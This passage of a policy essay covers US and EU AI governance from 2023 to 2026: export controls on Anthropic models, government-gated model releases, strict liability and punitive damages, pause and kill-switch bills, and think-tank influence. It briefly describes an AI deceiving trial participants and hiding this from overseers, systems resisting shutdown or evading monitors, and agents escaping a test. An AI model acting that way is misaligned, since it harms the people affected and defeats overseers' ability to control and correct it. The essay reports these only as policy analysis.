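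More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when access could resume. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access.

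On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes him as noting that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also offered the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. A licensing agency would normally set such conditions in a rule for all developers, but Anthropic made these promises while the government was deciding whether its products could return.

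### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model's release. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June, when it launched the model with around 20 partners.

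Accounts differ on how much control officials had. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers first needed clearance from the government. OpenAI wrote in its announcement only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The administration cleared a wide release on 7 July, and the public got the model two days later. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

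Neither company rejected government review itself. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both companies were soon pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a formal review process. Three years after Altman's testimony, the leading developers again had reason to want written rules, this time as protection against ad hoc decisions.

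### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps add up to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In his account, the administration now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He says the steps amount to licensing because the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries mainly that secret decisions invite abuse. For example, a president could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one developer's model while letting a competitor release its own.

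HSF Kramer, which advises businesses, warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for developers to stay out of the voluntary programme. Even before the export controls, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought the June order was laying the groundwork for licensing.

The administration bases its denial on the clause in Trump's order that disclaims compulsory licensing. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had helped delay the order, defended it by citing the clause and said Trump would not let a licensing system develop. Lutnick acted under a different law, so the clause is a weak answer to Conner.

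The timing weakens one part of Conner's argument. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, so its cooperation predated the crackdown on Anthropic. It also knew it might have to stagger the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners. Fear of similar treatment may explain why OpenAI accepted those terms, but not why it began talking to the government.

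Government involvement continued after both models were available. On 18 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The voluntary review framework that agencies finished in August was to exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption partly answers the open-source objection of 2023, but it would also cover a lower-cost open model that turned out to be dangerous. By early December, Congress had not passed a law setting out who may hold back a model and on what grounds.

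### The 2023 proposals beside the practice of 2026

| | Licensing as proposed in 2023 | Controls on Fable and Mythos | Limits on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new law | The 2018 export law, in a disputed new use | A request |
| Who needed approval | Every developer of a covered model | One company | One company |
| Starting point | No release without permission | Release allowed until the government objected | Release allowed, but the company agreed to wait |
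| Criteria | Safety standards known in advance | None published | None published |
| Who decided | An independent body, in the senators' framework | The Commerce Secretary | White House and cabinet officials |
| Appeal | Courts, as with most federal licences | Very limited | None, since the company had agreed |

Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's refusal of a licence in court, but Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from ordinary court review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers. Such a challenge takes time, and Anthropic chose to negotiate.

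A licence also protects its holder, because an agency must usually give notice and a chance to fix the problem before revoking it, except where public safety requires faster action. Fable had reportedly passed a government review, yet it lost its foreign users three days after launch.

In 2026 officials used a different power to hold back advanced models because of what the models might do. Supporters of licensing had wanted this, but with an independent regulator, common standards and a legal process to make such decisions fair and competent, all of which were missing. The 2023 objections to licensing apply at least as strongly to this improvised version. Just Security argues that large companies with access to the White House may prefer official discretion to a law, because they can influence officials and their smaller rivals can't. Anthropic's experience suggests that even a leading company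 can't rely on such influence.

In practice, licensing has returned only in part, since no general rule requires a developer to obtain approval before training or releasing a model. The export controls were compulsory and carried criminal penalties, but they lasted 18 days and rested on contested law. Government texts still use the word. Trump's order describes licensing as something the government is not doing, but Lutnick's letters required Anthropic to obtain a licence before a foreigner could use its models.

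## Strict liability and pauses: proposals that governments did not adopt

Strict liability, unlike licensing, would let a developer release a model without permission, but the developer would have to pay for any harm the model caused, however careful the developer had been. A pause would temporarily halt work on more powerful models. Neither idea had become federal law in the United States by December 2026. The European Union has adopted strict liability for defective software but abandoned a liability law specifically for AI.

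### Why a developer may take too little care

Under negligence, the usual American rule, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement for unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. People who do these things must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took precautions.

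In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that negligence suits against AI developers would usually fail because the victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count as one.

Strict liability can give a company too little reason to prevent very large harms, because the company can't pay more in damages than it has. For example, a company worth $100 billion might be about to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would benefit from a $200 million safeguard that removed the risk. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it would save money on average by skipping the safeguard.

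### Weil's remedy

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposed closing this gap with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter. Under his proposal, courts would award them for near misses, in which a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants and causes each of them $100,000 in harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million. The company might be able to pay $2 billion, but it could never pay for the catastrophe.

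Weil also wants legislatures to require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough capital to insure itself, couldn't deploy the model. In effect, insurers would help decide which models could be deployed, as a licensing agency would.

### Objections to liability

American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but that legislatures are more likely to do so.

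The size of the award also depends on a risk that nobody can measure well. If one expert witness put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the punitive damages would be $2 billion under the first estimate and $20 million under the second. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards would give developers a noisy signal and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

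He concedes that the scheme works poorly if near misses are rare. If only one in ten deployments as risky as the one in his example led to a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless courts raised the awards to make up for the missing cases. In the comments on his LessWrong summary, he also acknowledged that companies might eliminate the small failures that lead to lawsuits without doing much to reduce the large risk.

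Victims would still have to prove what caused the harm, since strict liability only relieves them of proving carelessness. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than damage from climate change, but openly available models complicate this. He thinks a court could hold Meta liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified Llama model, but not if Chinese developers learned from Llama, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model then caused harm. He therefore suggests that governments may need to regulate open models directly.

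*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made it hard for makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment to get insurance. It adds that nearly all such lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement, so courts would seldom establish what had gone wrong. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites contrary research suggesting that strict liability makes the law more predictable and reduces litigation.

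Trout would have the government insure risks too large for private insurers and charge developers according to their risk. The United States has a similar arrangement for nuclear power under a 1957 law that limits operators' liability and requires them to buy insurance. Weil rejects the comparison because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI. He wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

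### What legislators did with liability

| Text | Rule | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care, enforced by the Attorney General | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective products, including software | Adopted in October 2024 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Liability for fault, with easier proof for victims | Withdrawn in October 2025 |
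| AI LEAD Act | Product liability for AI, partly strict | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; referred to committee |
| Senate draft of September 2026 | Duty of care | Not enacted |

SB 1047 never proposed strict liability, and after the August 2024 amendments it would have required only "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard. SB 53, the law that followed, lets the state fine developers but gives victims of an AI catastrophe no new right to compensation.

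The European Parliament asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, according to its *AI liability directive*, an official history of the bill. The European Commission's milder proposal of September 2022 would have let courts presume a causal link unless the defendant disproved it, and let them order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

The IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported that the Commission listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal on 11 February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

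Vice President Vance had criticised European regulation in Paris on the day of the February announcement, and *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive following criticism from US Vice President* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) linked the two events. His speech is unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission takes more than a day to write its annual work programme. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes EU governments as indifferent to the directive from the start. Many doubted they needed it once the revised Product Liability Directive covered software.

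That directive is the closest thing to strict liability for AI in an adopted text. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective. The directive also does nothing about companies that can't afford to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act mainly to protect children from harmful chatbots. It includes strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill would cover almost any software that learns from data, not only frontier models. According to Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a victim could sue the business that deployed the system if the developer were insolvent. This would help someone harmed by a start-up's chatbot, but few businesses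 could pay for a catastrophe that had bankrupted a leading AI company.

The Senate draft included a duty of care, but bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of September 2026 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Two public appeals for a halt

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI the same year. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

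The letter also asked for oversight of large computing clusters, watermarking, audits and liability for harm caused by AI. Within seven months the White House had obtained promises on watermarking, and Biden had ordered companies to report large clusters. Governments did not adopt the letter's main request, a pause.

The institute's October 2025 statement was narrower but had no time limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon.

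### Bills to halt or shut down AI

American bills of 2026 proposed several kinds of halt:

| Bill | What would stop | When it could resume | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading AI data centres | After Congress passes laws on AI review, workers, energy and the environment | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced development temporarily | After a new federal department has rules and reviews in place | Unveiled in September |
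| AI Kill Switch Act | A particular system, by government order | Not fixed in the bill | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A particular system, by its developer | The developer decides | Blocked from fast passage in the Senate |

Senator Bernie Sanders sponsored the first with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the second with Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Breaking the ban could bring up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass.

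The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly than the institute does. According to the sponsors' summary, the definition includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which OpenAI's president said might count as artificial general intelligence. The bill might therefore permanently ban a product already on sale.

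The AI Kill Switch Act is more limited. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and cut off users. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Serious incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten unintended deaths.

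Sponsors presented the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) partly as a replacement for the export controls that had taken two Anthropic models offline in June. In *AI Already Too Powerful*, Lieu wrote, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and could also go to a federal appeals court, whereas Anthropic's options in June were much more limited.

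Lieu and Moran also cited the attack on Hugging Face, but their bill might not cover it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, where the attack began, and systems that a company hasn't offered to others. The test arguably ended when the agents escaped, but the bill should be clear on this point, since an escape prompted it.

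The bill may also exclude important models because it covers only systems whose development used more than $100 million of computation. At 2024 prices, that buys more than 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models didn't reach that total. But the bill may count experiments as well as the final training run toward the $100 million, and the department would have to update the definition every year, so officials could correct the problem.

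Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the developer in control of the kill switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent. Rand Paul objected, and the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

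### Why a pause is harder to legislate than disclosure

California can check whether a company has published a safety framework by looking at its website. To enforce a pause, officials would have to know that nobody was secretly training a more powerful model. Data centres are easy to find, but inspectors would need to distinguish training from ordinary use. A ban on building new data centres avoids this problem because construction sites are visible, but developers could keep training models in the ones they already have.

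A disclosure law also works reasonably well if only one country adopts it, whereas a country that pauses alone may lose its lead. Cappelletti describes competition with China as one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions. Sanders compares AI to nuclear weapons and notes that Ronald Reagan negotiated a treaty with the Soviet Union. His bill would make international agreements a goal of American policy, but the summary doesn't list them as a condition for the American pause.

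Supporters also haven't agreed on when a pause should end. Six months is a clear limit, but it isn't tied to whether AI has become safer. The 2025 statement sets a more sensible condition but doesn't say who would judge whether there is a scientific consensus. Sanders and Casar's condition is easier to check, because it depends on whether a department has rules. But a president could prolong the pause by leaving the department unstaffed, or end it early with weak rules.

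A conditional halt avoids most of these difficulties, since each company stops at its own threshold and resumes when its safeguards are ready. The Seoul commitments of 2024 included such a halt but were not legally binding. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes similar promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and presents the bill as a way to make the companies keep them. The bill goes further than those promises, because it would stop a developer even if its safeguards were adequate.

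### Three possible explanations

Industry opposition probably contributed to both failures. The Commission dropped its AI liability directive while technology companies were pressing for simpler rules. But only four months earlier the EU had adopted strict liability for software, which could cost developers more than the directive, which still required fault. Cost was an obvious obstacle to a pause until September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all supported slowing down. Congress still had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The industry's support also has limits, since Amodei opposes a general halt. Even the kill switch bill hasn't passed, although it should cost little, since Anthropic was able to turn off two models at short notice in June.

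Division within the AI safety community does less to explain why governments did not adopt strict liability than why they did not adopt pauses. Weil was replying to Markus Anderljung and two co-authors, who thought liability law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrived. Both sides considered liability useful but disagreed about how much weight it should carry. The dispute over pauses was sharper, as Evan Hubinger's criticism of pause campaigners showed. Broad support has not been enough either. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) quotes support from both ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and more moderate groups, yet the bill remains in committee.

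The explanation that best fits the evidence is that governments had no existing practice to copy. European law already had strict liability for defective products, and legislators extended it to software. Punitive damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen have no precedent, and no legislature has adopted them. Companies had written conditional halts into their policies before governments endorsed such halts at Seoul, but no company had tried an unconditional pause. The kill switch is an exception so far, though Congress has had only a few months to consider it.

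If that explanation is right, the short pauses and delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 could make a mandatory halt easier to legislate, because lawmakers now have examples to copy. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, he will be better placed to promote it in the next Congress, when his party will control the House and he will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber.

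## Fellowships, think tanks and bill sponsors: who carried the ideas

In the United States, fellows brought AI safety ideas into government offices, think-tank researchers testified or sent drafts, and advocacy groups helped write state bills. The British government recruited researchers directly. Much of the American funding came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, so critics have attacked the funding as often as the ideas.

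### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, trains people who understand AI or biotechnology and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, got the idea while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he kept meeting technical experts who were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for the first class, in 2022.

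Applicants for the 2027 class answer written questions, do interviews, provide references and take a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Successful applicants train part-time for three months, mostly online, in subjects such as memo writing and how the federal government works. They then approach offices that interest them, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and nearly all find a place.

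The host directs the fellow's work, but Horizon pays the fellow. At 2027 rates, a mid-level fellow gets $150,000 a year, made up of a $130,000 salary, $17,000 for benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That would pay 78 mid-level fellows for a year at those rates, not counting the cost of training and staff.

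By the end of 2025 Horizon's programmes had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy, according to its own review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*. More than 90% of former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

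These numbers show that the programme gets people into government, but not that it changes policy. The Examiner's most suggestive example is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, support limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. National security hawks also favour such limits, so Banks may have introduced it without the fellow's influence.

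Horizon's own profiles are somewhat better evidence. One fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

### RAND and the reporting duty

RAND, an organisation that runs four research centres for the federal government, had a more direct route into government texts. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's executive order, especially for Section 4, which contains the reporting duty for large models. Senator Ted Cruz recounted this in a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Process tracing can help establish how far RAND influenced that duty.

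On 19 April 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, advised a Senate subcommittee to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Six months later, Biden's executive order used the same law to require reports on all three. Matheny suggested a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs. If he counted each 16-bit calculation as 16 bit operations, that equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, a little below the order's threshold of 10^26.

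On 19 September his colleague Jeff Alstott proposed 10^26 itself. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, gave senators six recommendations. The figure was therefore public almost six weeks before Biden signed the order, whether or not the July version of the white paper on frontier AI included it. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations, but the text in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) doesn't fully bear this out:

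| Alstott's recommendation | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Report and secure clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips; check who uses them for very large computations | Reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second; rules to identify foreign cloud customers |
| Require good security for models above 10^26 operations | Developers report what security they have |
| Have outsiders assess models, and hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of red-team tests |
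| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing comparable in the provisions on powerful models |
| Make gene synthesis companies check their customers | A framework that encourages such checks |
| Screen synthetic genetic material above a set length | A screening framework that federally funded researchers' suppliers must follow |

Five of the six subjects appear in the order, mostly in a weaker form. The cluster threshold also differs, since 10,000 chips running at about 10^15 operations per second each would reach 10^19, a tenth of the order's limit. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported that Matheny had also called for licensing, which the order does not include. If RAND supplied drafts, officials either changed them substantially or received drafts that were milder than the testimony.

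The testimonies pass the hoop test, since officials could have read both before the order. They also share a law, three subjects and a number with the order, which is more distinctive than a general call for oversight. But others were making parts of the same case. In July 2023 the think tank CNAS (2023) proposed tracking data centres that could produce frontier models and checking who used them. Sella Nevo, director of a RAND centre, told VentureBeat (*The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*) that the order's provisions on protecting model weights were already in the July voluntary commitments, and that neither he nor his centre had been involved in the order or known about it.

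The order could even have influenced RAND. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House, and if RAND was already helping with the order in September, Alstott might have taken the 10^26 figure from a draft.

The closest thing to direct proof of RAND's influence is a remark by Matheny. According to the Examiner, he said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" expected the following week. He seems to have known about the action in advance, but the remark doesn't identify a particular provision, and heads of think tanks have reason to emphasise their influence to their staff. RAND has acknowledged giving officials technical advice. According to Cruz, its spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

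RAND therefore very likely influenced the order and probably influenced the reporting duty, but it remains unproven that RAND wrote that duty. Comparing what RAND sent with the White House's drafts from before and after its contributions would settle the matter. Cruz asked RAND in September 2024 to explain its role and name everyone who had worked on the order. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's White House files in January 2030, though confidential advice can stay closed for longer.

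### Researchers who joined the British taskforce

The British government brought in some of its advisers on secondment, meaning they worked for the government for a fixed period while keeping a job elsewhere. Divya Siddarth, who co-wrote the white paper, joined the Frontier AI Taskforce this way. The department had so little expertise that newcomers could shape the taskforce's work from the beginning.

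Paul Christiano, whose ideas shaped much of ARC Evals' proposal for responsible scaling policies, joined the taskforce's advisory board. Seven weeks after the taskforce announced the board, the British government put "responsible capability scaling" first in its list of safety practices for companies. Christiano could have recommended the idea as a board member, but officials could also have read ARC Evals' published version. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, so he advised both governments on testing.

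Other researchers worked mainly outside government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, advises the British government on extreme risks. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, co-wrote the white paper with researchers from GovAI and elsewhere. The paper had authors both inside the taskforce and in groups advising the government, so it is hard to say who persuaded officials.

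### Sponsors and companies that draft bills

In California, a legislator is a bill's author, but an outside group can be its official sponsor. Sponsors often suggest the bill, help draft it, find witnesses and lobby for votes. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement; Encode, which began as a youth movement; and Economic Security California, which campaigns on economic policy. Encode and Economic Security California also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project.

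The sponsors' role is easier to establish than RAND's because the sponsors declared it. Their continued involvement also helps explain why so much of SB 1047's language on definitions and disclosure returned after the veto. It doesn't show who wrote each clause, because Senator Wiener, his staff, the state's experts and companies also shaped the bills.

Companies usually influence a bill by asking for amendments, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. In October 2026, Anthropic circulated a federal bill of its own. David Sacks attacked the draft's scope but said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, in a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St. A company can draft technical rules that a small congressional office couldn't, but it also decides where the rules begin and which competitors they cover. If Congress passes a similar bill, text-reuse software could compare it with Anthropic's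 draft.

### A study of the safety community

Researchers have also asked how so many people in the safety community came to be in positions to give advice. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four activities through which the community recruits members and produces knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper argues that these activities reinforce one another and have turned several overlapping groups into a single epistemic community. The groups include effective altruists, longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) and people who study threats to human survival.

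The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who wants an ethical career. The student joins a reading group, discovers the community's forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers from the forums. Members spread this way into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to share ideas and assumptions. Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that this ensures the community will keep a voice in debates about AI.

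Their account fits Horizon's fellowships well, since career advice is one of the ways the community grows. It is weaker evidence about government texts, because none of the four places they studied is a legislature or ministry. They also chose not to examine in depth parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers. Those researchers have their own conferences, funders and routes into government, so the paper can't show how unusual the safety community is.

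### The funding controversy

The charge that one funder had too much influence rests on large sums. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2023 it gave RAND about $16 million, by Cruz's count. It later gave $6 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. His discretion makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy dictated RAND's research, but a donor can get the work it wants by choosing to fund a leader who already agrees with it.

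The second complaint is that audiences often didn't know about these ties. VentureBeat's reporter admitted writing about RAND's research on protecting AI models without noticing Open Philanthropy's funding or the authors' links to effective altruism. Neither Matheny's nor Alstott's 2023 testimony mentions Open Philanthropy. RAND's policy is to disclose who pays for its published research, and both documents state that testimony is not a research publication. The omission may therefore satisfy the policy, but senators could have judged the advice better if they had known about the ties.

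Matheny also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. His term was due to end in December 2023, so it overlapped with the writing of Biden's order. Cruz's letter treated him as a current member nine months after that date. It also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz was, however, an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he transferred a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

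Cruz argued that big AI companies were using such people to shape policy from the inside. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called Horizon's placements a conflict of interest. Export controls on chips are a better example of a favour to big companies than the reporting duty, which fell on the largest developers and spared nearly everyone else. Anthropic supported the controls, which could slow its Chinese competitors.

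In response to the accusations, Zwetsloot said Horizon worked independently of its donors, had other funders, took no policy positions and refused money from anyone who wanted a particular outcome. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Nevo objected to Politico's "conspiratorial tone" and said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". He added that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so most people with experience in the field had met them.

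Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House in 2021. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, according to records the Examiner obtained. Taxpayers therefore paid him, whereas Horizon pays its fellows from donations. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had also used the law that allowed his appointment.

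Critics also say the community's agenda is too narrow. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that technical safety research couldn't answer the most important questions without studying society as well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building its own institutions, the field escaped some of academia's faults but may also have lost some of its strengths. These objections would apply even if the money had come from many donors. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee, who were also worried about quality, questioned how research from groups such as RAND might influence NIST, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

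### Money and access on the other side

Opponents of AI regulation have spent more openly on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the end of the year it had raised $125 million, more than ten times what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

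The safety side has since begun spending on elections too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two of the leading AI companies, or their executives, were now funding opposite sides, which makes it harder to treat "the industry" as a single interest.

Investors also had better access to the White House than fellows did. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. Sacks also co-chairs the president's science and technology council, whose members include Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Yet Sacks's phone call to Trump in May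 2026 only delayed and slightly weakened the order on frontier models.

### Which channels worked after January 2025

Sponsors of state bills lost the least when Trump took office, because they didn't depend on the White House. California's SB 53 became law eight months later. The main risk they face is that Congress or the courts will override their laws.

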